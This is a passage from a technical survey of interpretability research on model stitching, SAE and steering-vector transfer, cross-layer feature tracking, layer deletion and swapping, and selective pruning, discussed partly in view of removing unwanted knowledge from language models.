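| Gemma-2 2B, 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe the joined models' performance as close to that of the originals, and take this as evidence that models trained on the same data share features despite differing in size. The losses are far better than two incompatible halves would give, but the loss is a logarithm, which makes the gaps look small. When the first layers of GPT-2 small feed GPT-2 medium, the joined model gives the correct next token, on geometric average, about 73% of the probability that GPT-2 medium gives it. For the Gemma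 pair, the figure is about 40%. No joined model did better than the weaker member of its pair.

The last result differs from the image experiments, in which layers from a better network improved a weaker receiver. The training objective may explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues trained their maps to improve the receiver's accuracy. Chen and colleagues instead trained T↓ to reproduce the smaller model's own activations, so anything extra the larger model computed counted as an error.

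Chen and colleagues also tested round trips, in which they mapped activations into the other model's space and straight back before the original model continued. Going from the smaller model to the larger and back raised the loss by less than 1% in all three pairs. Going from the larger to the smaller and back raised it by 1.4% for GPT-2, 4.7% for Pythia and 13% for Gemma, because a smaller space cannot hold everything in a larger one. Round trips skip the other model's layers, so they show only that the maps nearly undo each other.

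In all three pairs, the two models shared training data and a tokenizer. Compatibility seems narrower between models with less in common. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) fitted affine maps between independently trained language models, which worked only in the last one or two layers. The maps depended on compatible tokenizers and worked better from stronger models to weaker ones than the other way round. The paper therefore attributes the compatibility to similar outputs, not to shared reasoning. This is plausible because two models that predict the same next word must both encode that prediction by the final layer, however they arrived at it.

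Even between models of the same family, a map can fit well and still be useless. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, mapped the activations of Pythia-160M to those of Pythia-410M while both models read the same question, which required combining several facts. After rescaling to a standard length, the mapped and actual activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.97, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. But when the mapped activations replaced the larger model's own at one layer, the share of its replies that contained the correct answer fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. The mapped vectors were far too short, but correcting their length raised the share only to 0.8%. Reinserting the larger model's own activations by the same method changed nothing, so the insertion method did not cause the drop.

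The joined model scored 0.6% with mapped activations from the wrong question, about the same as with those from the right one. This may be because activations for different prompts share a large component. A map could then achieve a high cosine similarity by reproducing that component while losing the smaller differences that distinguish questions. The experiment is weak evidence against activation transfer in general, because it covers one pair of models and one layer, and the receiver rarely answered correctly to begin with. It does show that a map with a high similarity score still has to be tested by running the joined model.

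### Transferring sparse autoencoders

A map that is too inaccurate to run one model on another's activations may still be good enough to carry over individual directions. Chen and colleagues tested this first with sparse autoencoders. An SAE for the smaller model computes its feature strengths as z = σ(Eh + e), where σ is a nonlinear function, and rebuilds the activations as Dz + k, where the columns of *D* are the dictionary's directions. To use this SAE on the larger model, one can map the larger model's activations down with T↓, apply the SAE and map the result back up with T↑. Because both maps are affine, they can be merged with the SAE's own weights. If T↓(h) = W↓h + c↓ and T↑(h) = W↑h + c↑, the new SAE has the weights

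E′ = EW↓, e′ = Ec↓ + e, D′ = W↑D, k′ = W↑k + c↑

The result is an ordinary SAE for the larger model, and using it does not require the smaller model or any further training.

The transferred sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs the larger model's activations less accurately than the original SAE reconstructs the smaller model's. In the Gemma pair, the original left 21% of the variance unexplained and the transferred SAE left 42%. The figures were 11% and 39% for GPT-2, and 17% and 52% for Pythia. One reason is that all the transferred directions lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the smaller model has, so the SAE cannot detect anything the larger model represents outside that subspace.

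The transferred SAE was, however, a valuable starting point for training. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-160M from transferred weights and from random ones. The transferred version needed 30% to 50% less computation to explain around 90% of the variance, even including the computation for the stitch, which was only about 1% of that for a full SAE run. The saving assumes that an SAE for the smaller model already exists, and it disappears for small dictionaries, which take little computation to train anyway. The transferred directions also rotated less during training than random ones, so many of them were already near their final positions.

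### Transferring steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Chen and colleagues used steering vectors to make Gemma-2 reply in other languages. For each language, they subtracted the model's average activation on English text from its average on text in that language and scaled the difference to length 1. Call the result *v*. During generation, they replaced each activation *h* with

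h + (m − h·v)v

which sets the component of *h* along *v* to *m*, its average value on text in the target language. To transfer a vector, they multiplied it by the stitching matrix, rescaled it and recalculated *m* in the receiving model. None of the 163 test prompts asked for a reply in another language. These are the percentages of replies in the target language for five of the twenty languages:

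| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Danish | 42 | 25 | 65 | 14 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

German transferred almost perfectly in both directions, while Latvian did not transfer at all. Transfer tended to work better for languages that are more common in web text. This is likely because the map learned from mostly English web pages, which gave it little information about directions that matter only for Latvian. For French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the 2B model's vectors worked much better in the 9B model than the 9B model's own vectors did. A ratio of transferred to original performance can therefore be misleading, because the receiving model's own vector is not always the best available.

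Transfer was weaker for vectors that make a model follow formatting instructions. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because those vectors depend on activations near special chat tokens, which were absent from the map's training data. If so, the quality of a stitch depends heavily on the text used to fit it, and an average loss on web text would not show where it fails.

Steering can succeed even when the map loses most of the detail, because only one direction has to be roughly right. *VERS* (2026) took a direction from Qwen3 1.7B that reduces expressions of doubt in a model's reasoning and mapped it into larger Qwen3 models. The mapped direction shortened the reasoning and reduced doubt at every size tested, up to 235 billion weights, although its strength had to be tuned for each model. The study also mapped the larger models' activations down to the 1.7B model, where one component described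 them in words and another rebuilt them from the description. Rebuilding an activation requires all the important directions to be right, and the rebuilt activations accounted for only 33% to 39% of the variance, compared with 63% for the 1.7B model's own activations.

### Which features transfer

To find out what kinds of feature a stitch preserves, Chen and colleagues had another language model rewrite sentences with the same grammar but different content. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed an SAE feature as structural if it was active in every version of a sentence (such as a feature for the last comma in a list) and as semantic if it was active in only some versions (such as a feature for food).

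Chen and colleagues then scored each feature by its contribution to predicting the next token (its activation multiplied by its weight in that prediction) and correlated the scores before and after transfer. In the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred fairly consistently. Semantic features varied more, with many transferring very well and many very badly. They suggest that a larger model uses most of its extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, while the dimensions that handle basic language stay much the same. The evidence is only correlational, and the sorting method is crude because it depends on how well the other model rewrites the sentences.

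A developer might want to remove a model's knowledge of a narrow subject, and such knowledge would presumably count as semantic. A direction for that subject found in a small model might therefore transfer to a larger one almost perfectly or hardly at all, and the average transfer score would not indicate which.

### Good stitches between mismatched layers

If successful stitching means that two layers contain similar information, it should work best between layers that do similar jobs. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) tested this with 16 small residual networks trained to sort tiny images into ten classes. They joined every pair of networks at every combination of blocks, using task loss matching. A layer of the sender generally worked well at any point in the receiver that was at the same relative depth or earlier, although they had expected each layer to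 match only one or two others. The receiver could take activations from near the end of the sender, process them through almost all of its own layers, and still classify the images accurately. Stitches involving untrained networks mostly failed, so the other stitches did not succeed simply because the maps were too powerful.

Hernandez and colleagues proposed two explanations. The first is that later layers may keep more detail about the image than researchers usually assume, or the map may need to pass on only the class. The second is that the map may produce artificial activations that differ from those the receiver normally gets but still trigger the right answer. They could not tell from their measurements which explanation was correct.

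Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found strong evidence for artificial activations. They trained ten copies each of a residual network (ResNet-18) and a small vision transformer (ViT-Ti) from different random weights, and gave each similarity measure two simple checks. Within one network, every layer should be most similar to itself. Between two copies, every layer should be most similar to the layer in the same position. The table gives the percentage of layers that passed:

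| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, ViT | Two copies, ResNet | Two copies, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96 | 35 |
| Stitching, task loss matching | 64 | 24 | 35 | 10 |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100 | 100 | 66 | 12 |

Under task loss matching, most layers of the vision transformer appeared more similar to some other layer than to themselves. Balogh and Jelasity then trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal activations from unusual ones. In many cases the detector perfectly separated the stitched activations from normal ones, even though the joined network was highly accurate. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where the map started as the identity and leaving it unchanged would have preserved the original network. Training on the task loss had moved the activations out of their normal range because that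 slightly improved the answers.

### Colours, birdsong and noise

Two networks could use different information even if the activations were within the normal range. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) controlled which information their networks used. In one dataset, each handwritten digit had its own background colour, with every 0 on red, for example, and every 1 on green. A network could classify these images by shape or by colour. Smith and colleagues trained one network to use only shape and another to use only colour, then stitched the colour network into the shape network. At every layer they tried, the joined network was more accurate than the shape network by itself.

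The colour network might have passed on some information about shape without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a network trained on grey digits. They trained and tested the map only on colour patches, which contained no digits, but the joined network still assigned the colours to the digit network's ten outputs with 100% accuracy. They then replaced the first network with ten random vectors, one per class. They added noise to produce thousands of variations on each vector and used these as the input to the map, again with 100% accuracy.

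Larger networks gave similar results. When a photograph classifier was joined to a birdsong classifier just before the final layer, the joined network sorted ten kinds of photograph with 88% accuracy. The birdsong network's accuracy on its own task was 78%. Clustered noise fed into a network trained on ImageNet gave 97% to 100% accuracy from the third of six joining points onward. Joining at early layers is apparently much harder. The same noise gave less than 5% accuracy at the first two points, and accuracy on photographs was only 15% when the photograph network replaced the birdsong network's earliest layers.

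Smith and colleagues attribute the successes to clustering. If a sender puts each class in its own compact region of activation space, an affine map can move those regions to places that the receiver assigns to different answers, regardless of what the regions represent. Accuracy fell when the researchers added more noise, which made the clusters overlap.

Most of these tests depart from normal practice because they train the map on a task that the receiver never learned. Smith and colleagues did this to exclude any leak of relevant information. But the first experiment with colour and shape follows the usual procedure, and it is enough to show that a successful stitch does not imply shared information. It is less clear how far the criticism applies to the work of Chen and colleagues. Their maps had to reproduce the receiver's activations on varied text, and predicting the next token is a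 much richer task than choosing among ten classes. Clustering alone would probably not produce their results. However, nobody has run an equivalent of the colour test on their models.

### Stricter versions of the test

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching. When this method indicated that two layers were compatible, the mapped activations were also within the receiver's normal range. Its results also agreed well with the accuracy of simple probes trained on the layers, a separate measure of what the layers contained. They consider task loss matching still useful for negative results, because layers that fail such a lenient test are unlikely to be similar. Smith and colleagues are more cautious about failures, since training may not have found a good map.

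Direct matching can also be too strict or optimize the wrong thing, because it penalizes an error that has no effect on the receiver's output as much as an equal-sized error that changes it substantially. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) joined two large image models, SigLIP and DINOv2, by matching activations at the join. This made the activations there similar but left a relatively large difference in the receiver's final output, evidently because the later layers were sensitive to the small errors that remained.

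Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, showed that even with direct matching, two networks can look similar when they use different information. They trained an image classifier on pictures in which the colour of one pixel revealed the class, then stitched it into an ordinary classifier. In the deeper layers, every standard way of training the map made the two networks look highly similar.

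They solve this by changing the images used to train the map. For an ordinary image *x*, they start with random noise and adjust its pixels until the first *i* layers of *f* produce almost the same activations for the resulting image, *x′*, as for *x*. They train the map on such images, using *g*'s response to *x′* as the target, and test the joined network on ordinary images. If *g* relies on the same properties as *f*, it will respond to *x′* much as it does to *x*, and the map will also work on ordinary images. If *g* relies on something that *f* ignores, *x′* will probably lack it, so the map will learn from the wrong targets and fail on ordinary images.

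With this method, the similarity between the telltale-pixel network and the ordinary one fell to chance. Similarity was highest for a network stitched to itself, then decreased in the expected order for one with different starting weights, one trained first without labels, and the one that used the pixel. Networks trained to resist adversarial images, which contain small alterations designed to cause mistakes, had seemed similar to ordinary networks under standard stitching, but the stricter version revealed clear differences.

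Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no independent measure of true similarity exists, so they can check their method only against cases where the right answer seems obvious. They also tested only image classifiers. Applying the method to text would require a different way to construct the matching inputs, because tokens are discrete and cannot be adjusted gradually like pixels.

### Compatible but not separable

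A low stitching penalty therefore supports only the claim that, for the task and data tested, some affine map turns the sender's activations into something the receiver's remaining layers can use. Direct matching on varied data gives stronger evidence that the two layers also represent similar things, and the method of Athanasiadis and colleagues gives stronger evidence still.

None of these tests shows that either network has separable parts, because a stitch transfers the whole activation vector and never tests what happens when part of it is missing. Any network stitches perfectly to itself with the identity map, however entangled its abilities are. In the ten-unit layer, tasks A and B shared units 4, 5 and 6. If a copy of that network had its units in a different order, a map that restores the order would stitch it to the original without loss, but removing task A would damage task B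 in both networks.

The same applies to single directions. The German steering vector worked in both Gemma models, so each model has a direction that can make it reply in German. Chen and colleagues did not test whether deleting that direction would remove a model's ability to write German, or whether the model could still write Dutch afterward.

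## Following features through the layers of one language model

A feature needs no learned map to get from layer 10 to layer 20 of the same model, because both layers use the same residual stream. Suppose a block in layer 10 adds the vector *ad* to the stream, where *d* is a direction of length 1 that marks French text and *a* is the strength of the signal. A unit in a later layer multiplies the stream by its input weights *w*. Leaving out the rescaling step, the result includes the term

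a(w · d)

This term is the same whether the unit is in layer 11 or layer 30.

The signal can still fade in relative terms. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, found that the average length of the activation vector grows with depth. Each block first rescales the stream to a standard size, so a contribution of fixed strength counts for less in layer 30 than in layer 11. Blocks in between can also cancel or re-encode the signal, so researchers have to measure how long real features last. The result depends partly on what counts as the same feature at two depths, which researchers using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have defined in three different ways.

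### Matching neighbouring dictionaries

The most direct approach is to train a separate SAE for each layer and look for pairs of similar entries. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, did this with Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model for which Google DeepMind has published an SAE for every layer. Each dictionary they used has about 16,000 entries in arbitrary order, so entry 512 for layer 19 may correspond to entry 9,000 for layer 20. Their method, SAE Match, finds the one-to-one pairing that minimises the total squared distance between the weights of paired entries, without running any text through the model.

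Differences in scale between layers complicate the matching. An entry in these SAEs becomes active only above a learned threshold θ, and the thresholds grow as the stream grows. Balagansky and colleagues therefore divided each entry's input weights by its θ and multiplied its output direction by θ. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged but makes the lengths of the output directions reflect the size of the stream at that layer. The adjustment improved the matches.

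GPT-4o mini judged the pairs by comparing written descriptions of the two entries and rating them as the same, possibly the same or different. Almost no pairs in the early layers got the top rating, and the share began to rise only after layer 10. Similarity declined gradually from starting points at layers 10, 12 and 20 but stayed substantial for about five layers.

The poor results in early layers may come partly from the SAEs. On average, 141 entries are active per token in the layer 2 dictionary, 59 in layer 3 and 125 in layer 4. Two dictionaries that divide the activations so differently will have few equivalent entries, even if the model's features have not changed. When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more similar numbers of active entries, the matches predicted the next layer's activations better. But the original numbers stay between 68 and 83 from layer 5 until the last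 layer, so they do not explain why matching stayed poor until layer 10. Early features may also respond to several unrelated things, which would make their descriptions hard to compare.

Balagansky and colleagues also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the stream with one layer's SAE, relabelled the active entries according to the matches, and decoded them with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 onwards, the model lost little accuracy in predicting text. But reusing the first layer's reconstruction without any matching did just as well in later layers and better in early ones, so the test mainly shows that the stream changes little over a single layer.

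### One dictionary for all layers

Lawson and colleagues avoided matching features across layers by training a single SAE on all of a model's layers at once. Each layer's activation vector for each token was a separate training example. A feature is then a fixed direction, and it counts as the same feature in every layer where that direction appears. Most of the models they studied were from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights.

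They expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. Instead, a feature was usually active at only one layer for a given token, and that layer varied between tokens. To measure this, they treated a feature's activity on a token as a probability distribution over layers. If h(t, ℓ) is the feature's activation for token *t* at layer ℓ, then

P(ℓ) = h(t, ℓ) / [h(t, 1) + h(t, 2) + … + h(t, L)]

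where *L* is the number of layers. The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature is active at only one layer. Within a single token, the variance was on the order of 1% to 10% of the same feature's variance over many tokens. That pooled variance was in turn 54% to 88% of the variance over all features together. So a typical feature is not tied to any particular depth, but on each token it appears only briefly. It might be active at layer 3 in one sentence and at layer 8 in another.

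The method may make features seem shorter-lived than they are. The SAE keeps only the 32 strongest entries for each activation vector, so a feature that is still present but weaker than 32 others counts as off. The SAE would also miss a feature whose direction changes between layers. Lawson and colleagues tested for changing directions with a "tuned lens", a learned map for each layer that translates its activations into the final layer's coordinates. With these maps, features on a single token spread over more layers, but the overall pattern remained. This does not completely rule out changing directions, because the maps were trained to reproduce the model's predictions and may not align every feature.

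### Crosscoders

A crosscoder drops the requirement that a feature keep its direction. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from the AI company Anthropic, define it as an SAE that reads from several layers and reconstructs all of them. If h₁, …, h_L are the activations of one token at each layer, the feature strengths are

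z = ReLU(E₁h₁ + … + E_L h_L + e)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The reconstruction of layer *l* is D_l z + k_l. Each feature therefore has one strength per token but a separate direction at every layer, given by a column of D_l. Training minimises the squared reconstruction errors, summed over layers, plus a penalty that multiplies each feature's strength by the total length of its directions. If a feature is absent from some layer, the penalty pushes its direction there towards zero, so the lengths show how strongly the feature is present at each depth.

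A crosscoder can make a description of the model much shorter by listing a feature once instead of once per layer. Lindsey and colleagues give the example of two features that are present in five successive layers and combine to produce a third, present in the last three. Separate SAEs for each layer would need thirteen entries (5 + 5 + 3) to describe this, while an ideal crosscoder would need three.

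A crosscoder trained on an 18-layer model had a clearly lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features, which suggests that much of the structure in one layer recurs in others. However, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss.

Most crosscoder features were strongest in one layer and weaker on either side. Some disappeared suddenly, but more faded gradually, and many remained substantial across most or all of the model. Feature directions were much more stable than expected by chance but still drifted considerably, even across layers where the feature remained strong. One feature lasted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly.

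Part of this drift seems to come from the MLP blocks. Lindsey and colleagues trained another crosscoder on the stream before an MLP block and on the block's output. The features fell into three clear groups: those present only before the block, only in its output, or in both. The shared features had only weakly similar directions in the two places, which suggests the block copies many features onto new directions without otherwise changing them.

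Drift may explain some of the difference between the last two methods. In a dictionary of fixed directions, a feature that rotates between layers would look like one feature disappearing and another appearing. The crosscoder could instead wrongly merge two different properties that nearly always occur together. It also reads every layer at once, so a feature's strength does not show which layer computed it. Lindsey and colleagues add that a gradual increase over several layers is ambiguous, since the layers may compute the feature jointly or one may compute it and the next amplify it.

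If a feature's direction drifts between layers, a developer who tries to remove the feature by subtracting its layer 10 direction at layer 20 could miss much of it.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

All three methods assume that the SAE finds features that belong to the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this assumption by training two SAEs on the output of the same MLP block in Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 entries and saw the same data in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

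Paulo and Belrose then searched for the best one-to-one pairing between the two dictionaries, once using input weights and once using output directions. They counted an entry as shared if both searches gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of entries were shared. For larger SAEs with 131,000 entries, trained on a block of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine seeds for the Pythia block, on average about 35% of a dictionary's entries still appeared in none of the others.

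At least one of the unshared entries was meaningful. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its nearest available partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. Failing to find a feature in one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

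The overlap between SAEs fell with dictionary size and rose with training time. SAEs that use a penalty to limit the number of active entries overlapped more than SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest entries. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% of entries in common, but with smaller dictionaries and the penalty method. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations but not the definitive list of a model's features.

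This makes any count of shared features hard to interpret by itself. Suppose 40% of the entries for layer 10 have a close match at layer 11. If two dictionaries trained on layer 10 with different seeds would share only 42%, the model may have carried nearly all its features forward, with most of the missing matches due to the SAEs. A fair count therefore needs this same-layer control, much like the BnB control in the copying experiments.

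Using the same seed creates the opposite problem. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the Gemma collection had started from the same seed, and they argue that the matches Balagansky and colleagues found probably depend on this. Two dictionaries with the same starting weights, trained on similar activations, might learn similar entries when independent ones would not. Balagansky and colleagues found that pairing entries by number gave a poor fit, so the shared seed does not simply give matching entries the same numbers. Even so, their estimate of about five layers needs to be replicated with independent seeds.

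A single dictionary for all layers avoids the matching problem, but its features still depend on the seed. Another run could produce a different list of lasting features, even if the average pattern over depth stayed the same.

### Deleting and swapping single layers

Tracking a feature shows where it is present, but not whether the model needs the layers that carry it. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, using four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights. Without retraining the models, they deleted one layer at a time, so that the stream passed through its position unchanged, or swapped two neighbouring layers.

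The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top next-token predictions. Even at 95% agreement, the damage could be noticeable. If the changes were independent, a 20-token reply would stay the same only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

Changes to the first and last layers did the most damage. Deleting or moving the first layer severely damaged every model and made its predictions very uncertain. Lad and colleagues suggest that this layer is an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors, because it translates each token into the format the later layers use. Without it, the later layers have almost no information about the current token. Swapping the last two layers was just as harmful in some models, but GPT-2 models kept most of their predictions. In the middle, swapping two layers generally did less harm than deleting one, so at least some of their operations can happen in either order.

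To explain why depth matters in this way, Lad and colleagues propose four stages, based on 16 models from five families:

1. *Detokenization.* Early attention heads look mostly at nearby tokens, and some specialise in joining the pieces of a long word.
2. *Feature engineering.* The model builds up more abstract properties. A linear probe could best tell whether "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences by using activations from the middle layers. Yet applying the model's final output step to the stream at this depth gave very uncertain predictions, so the model had not yet turned those properties into a choice of word.
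3. *Prediction ensembling.* From about the midpoint, the number of neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens increases. In GPT-2 XL, probes that combined several such neurons predicted whether the next word would end in "-ing" better than probes on single ones.
4. *Residual sharpening.* Near the end, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens become more common, and the model settles on its answer.

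They tested the fourth stage by running each layer in a block of five twice. When the block was in the second half of the model, the predictions became more confident. Repeating layers about 80% to 90% of the way through the model also improved scores on standard tests.

The stages fit the experiments better as a description of average behavior than as separate modules. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer can contribute to several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. Stages are defined by the kind of processing rather than by subject matter, so deleting the layers that build features would remove much more than a model's knowledge of, say, virology.

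### Rearranging the middle of a model

Deleting a single layer leaves nearly all the others in their usual places. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tried much larger changes in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. They compare the middle layers to painters who pass a canvas down a line, each adding a few strokes. If the painters all understand the same kind of picture, they can still do useful work in a different order.

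The main models were Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, which has 24. Sun and colleagues left the first and last few layers alone and changed how everything between them ran. They did not retrain Llama 2, while the main BERT tests included the usual fine-tuning for each task. The table lists the changes from least to most harmful, based on typical scores over several tests:

| Change | How the middle layers run |
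|---|---|
| Looped parallel | all receive the same input, and the average of their outputs goes through them again, for three rounds |
| Random order | one after another in a shuffled order |
| Reversed order | from last to first |
| Parallel | all receive the same input, and their outputs are averaged once |
| Skipped | not at all |
| Centre layer repeated | copies of the centre layer take the place of the others |

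All of these changes except repeating the centre layer made performance decline gradually rather than collapse immediately. Sun and colleagues also compared the activation vectors of different layers. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the vectors formed four or five groups: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, the large middle, and the last layer or two. Even vectors from opposite ends of the middle group were similar. Skipping the same percentage of layers had similar effects in the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2.

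Robustness varied more between tasks. Scores on tests of common sense and word reference declined slowly. Under most of the changes, scores fell much more on school mathematics problems and, to a lesser extent, on science questions. In one problem about the cost of clothes, the parallel version of Llama 2 set up the correct calculation but gave 3 × $16.50 as $50.50. Steps in arithmetic often depend on earlier results, so layers working at the same time, without each other's results, could plausibly make such mistakes.

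Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2, but Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order. Robustness may therefore depend partly on how a model was trained, and results from one model family may not apply to another.

Sun and colleagues skipped some of Llama 2's layers and fine-tuned the rest on science questions. Fine-tuning slowed the decline in performance when they skipped less than 30% of the layers, but made performance worse beyond that. They also describe an earlier study in which Kim and colleagues removed layers from language models and retrained what remained. Those models stayed worse at factual questions and long answers, even though much of the lost material had apparently been redundant. A model can therefore have a lasting loss of particular abilities even when its average score drops only slightly.

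### How much depth do models use?

If a model can do without several middle layers, it may have more depth than it needs. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) examines this possibility, and *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) examines it in the Qwen2.5 family. The second study compares base models, models trained to follow instructions, and models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning. The models have between 1.5 and 32 billion weights.

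The study of Qwen2.5 estimates how much of its depth a model uses by measuring how much each layer changes the direction of the residual stream and at which depth the final prediction begins to appear. It finds underused depth at every scale and with every kind of training, even in reasoning models and on harder tasks.

Both measurements are indirect, and the study calls for better-validated ones. A layer could add a small vector that hardly changes the stream's direction but contains the one fact needed to answer a question. "Underused" therefore describes a layer's typical contribution and does not mean the layer can be safely deleted.

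### Exchanging layers between fine-tuned copies

Moving a layer within a model changes its position but not its training. To test the effect of training instead, one can replace a layer with the one at the same position in another fine-tuned copy of the model. Neyshabur and colleagues found that such copies stay close together after fine-tuning, so their layers should be fairly easy to exchange.

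*Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) puts this to practical use. The method fine-tunes two copies, or "experts", of one pretrained model, one on text in a target language and the other on mathematics problems in English. The combined model takes its first and last layers from the language expert and its middle layers from the mathematics expert. The purpose is to solve mathematics problems in a language for which the developers have no mathematics training data.

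The choice of layers fits the stages that Lad and colleagues describe. The first layers turn words into a more abstract form and the last layers turn the result back into words, so both depend heavily on which language the text is in. The middle layers would then do most of the processing shared across languages.

Where layers from different experts met, the method inserted a few buffer layers whose weights were averages of the two experts' weights. These were meant to keep a layer from receiving its input directly from one that had been fine-tuned separately. The most informative result is that the buffers brought no statistically significant benefit over using the mathematics expert's own layers, so the experts had evidently not developed incompatible formats.

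An important reason for this, according to the study, is that the fine-tuning was short, so the two copies had not moved far apart. It is uncertain how much longer fine-tuning could last before the layers no longer fit. The limit probably depends on depth, since exchanging middle layers worked better than exchanging early or late ones in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*.

A successful exchange also does not show that mathematical ability is located in the middle layers. The other layers of the combined model come from the same pretrained ancestor, which presumably could already do some mathematics. The exchange moves what fine-tuning added, so it does not show where the original ability was. Removing the middle layers would damage the model's fluency in the target language as well as its mathematics.

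### A common format or redundant work

Middle layers may tolerate so much rearrangement because they share a format, which lets each perform its own function on input from a layer that does not normally precede it. Another possibility is that their work overlaps, so losing one hardly matters. Both explanations could be true, but if the layers only share a format, removing one would lose its distinct function.

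The evidence for a common format is strong. Shuffled layers did better than skipped ones, so they still contributed something useful when their input came from a different layer than usual. Redundancy cannot explain this, because if the middle layers added nothing beyond what the others provided, running them out of order would be no better than skipping them. The similar activation vectors and the smooth joins between fine-tuned copies also point to a common format. But the format is only loosely common, since the crosscoder results show that individual features drift even while the stream as a whole changes slowly.

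Sun and colleagues also argue that the layers do different jobs, because replacing them with copies of the centre layer was catastrophic. That result is less decisive than it seems, because skipping the layers also removes their separate contributions and did much less harm. Most of the damage must therefore come from repeatedly adding the same layer's output, which Sun and colleagues found pushes the stream out of its usual range. The advantage of shuffling over skipping and the sharp decline in mathematics are better evidence that the layers do different jobs.

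A common format explains why layer 16 can process the output of layer 14, but not why the final prediction is usually right without layer 15. Either layer 15 adds little for most tokens, or other layers supply much the same information. Lad and colleagues favour the second explanation, overlapping pathways, and cite research in which later layers partly compensate for missing ones. Their averages over ordinary text cannot separate the two possibilities, because a layer that is vital for one token in fifty would barely affect the average.

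A fact is harder to remove when several layers contribute to it in the same way. Suppose three middle layers each add 1 unit along a direction *d*, and a later layer needs at least 1 unit to produce some dangerous fact. Deleting any one or two of the three layers leaves at least 1 unit, so the model still produces the fact. A test that deletes one layer at a time would therefore make all three look unimportant, although the model needs at least one of them to produce the fact. To remove the fact, a developer would have to find and edit all three, and each edit could damage something else that the layer does.

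A common format can make the same job easier. If all three contributions point along *d*, removing the component along *d* from the stream after the third layer eliminates them in a single edit, without changing anything else the layers do. This works only if later layers do not write the fact again and nothing else depends on *d*. Drift may also make the edit harder, since the three layers may use somewhat different directions. If Lawson and colleagues are right that a feature's depth varies from token to token, an edit at one depth may work for some sentences and come too early for others.

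## Switching off parts to see whether abilities separate

To test whether a model's abilities are separable, researchers remove parts of it, usually smaller than a layer. After each removal, they need at least two scores, one for the ability they want to remove and one for everything else. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* (2022) describes what complete success might look like, with researchers removing every part of a model except those that write code and the model then continuing a passage of Shakespeare with a program. The study only compared activations in OPT, a family of open language models from Meta. Texts of the same type sometimes produced similar activations, but this was not strong evidence for or against separate parts. Removing parts and measuring the damage is a more direct test.

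### Selective pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, call their version of this test selective pruning. In the main experiment, the forget set is computer code and the retain set is general text from the Pile, a large public collection. For each neuron *n*, they calculate the average size of its activation on each set, I(n), ignoring the sign. The neuron's score is then

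score(n) = I_forget(n) / (I_retain(n) + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose two neurons both have an average activation of 0.6 on code, but on general text one averages 0.1 and the other 0.6. The first scores about 6 and the second about 1. Both are equally active on code, but pruning removes the first much sooner because the model seems to use it for little else.

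At each step, Pochinkov and Schoots delete the 2% of neurons with the highest scores by setting their weights to zero. They then test the model, recalculate the remaining neurons' scores, and repeat without retraining until no neurons are left. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of tokens for which the model's most likely prediction is correct.

The method takes little compute because it needs only activations, but it uses activity as a sign of importance. A neuron can be very active on code and still have little influence on the output.

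### From a curve to a score

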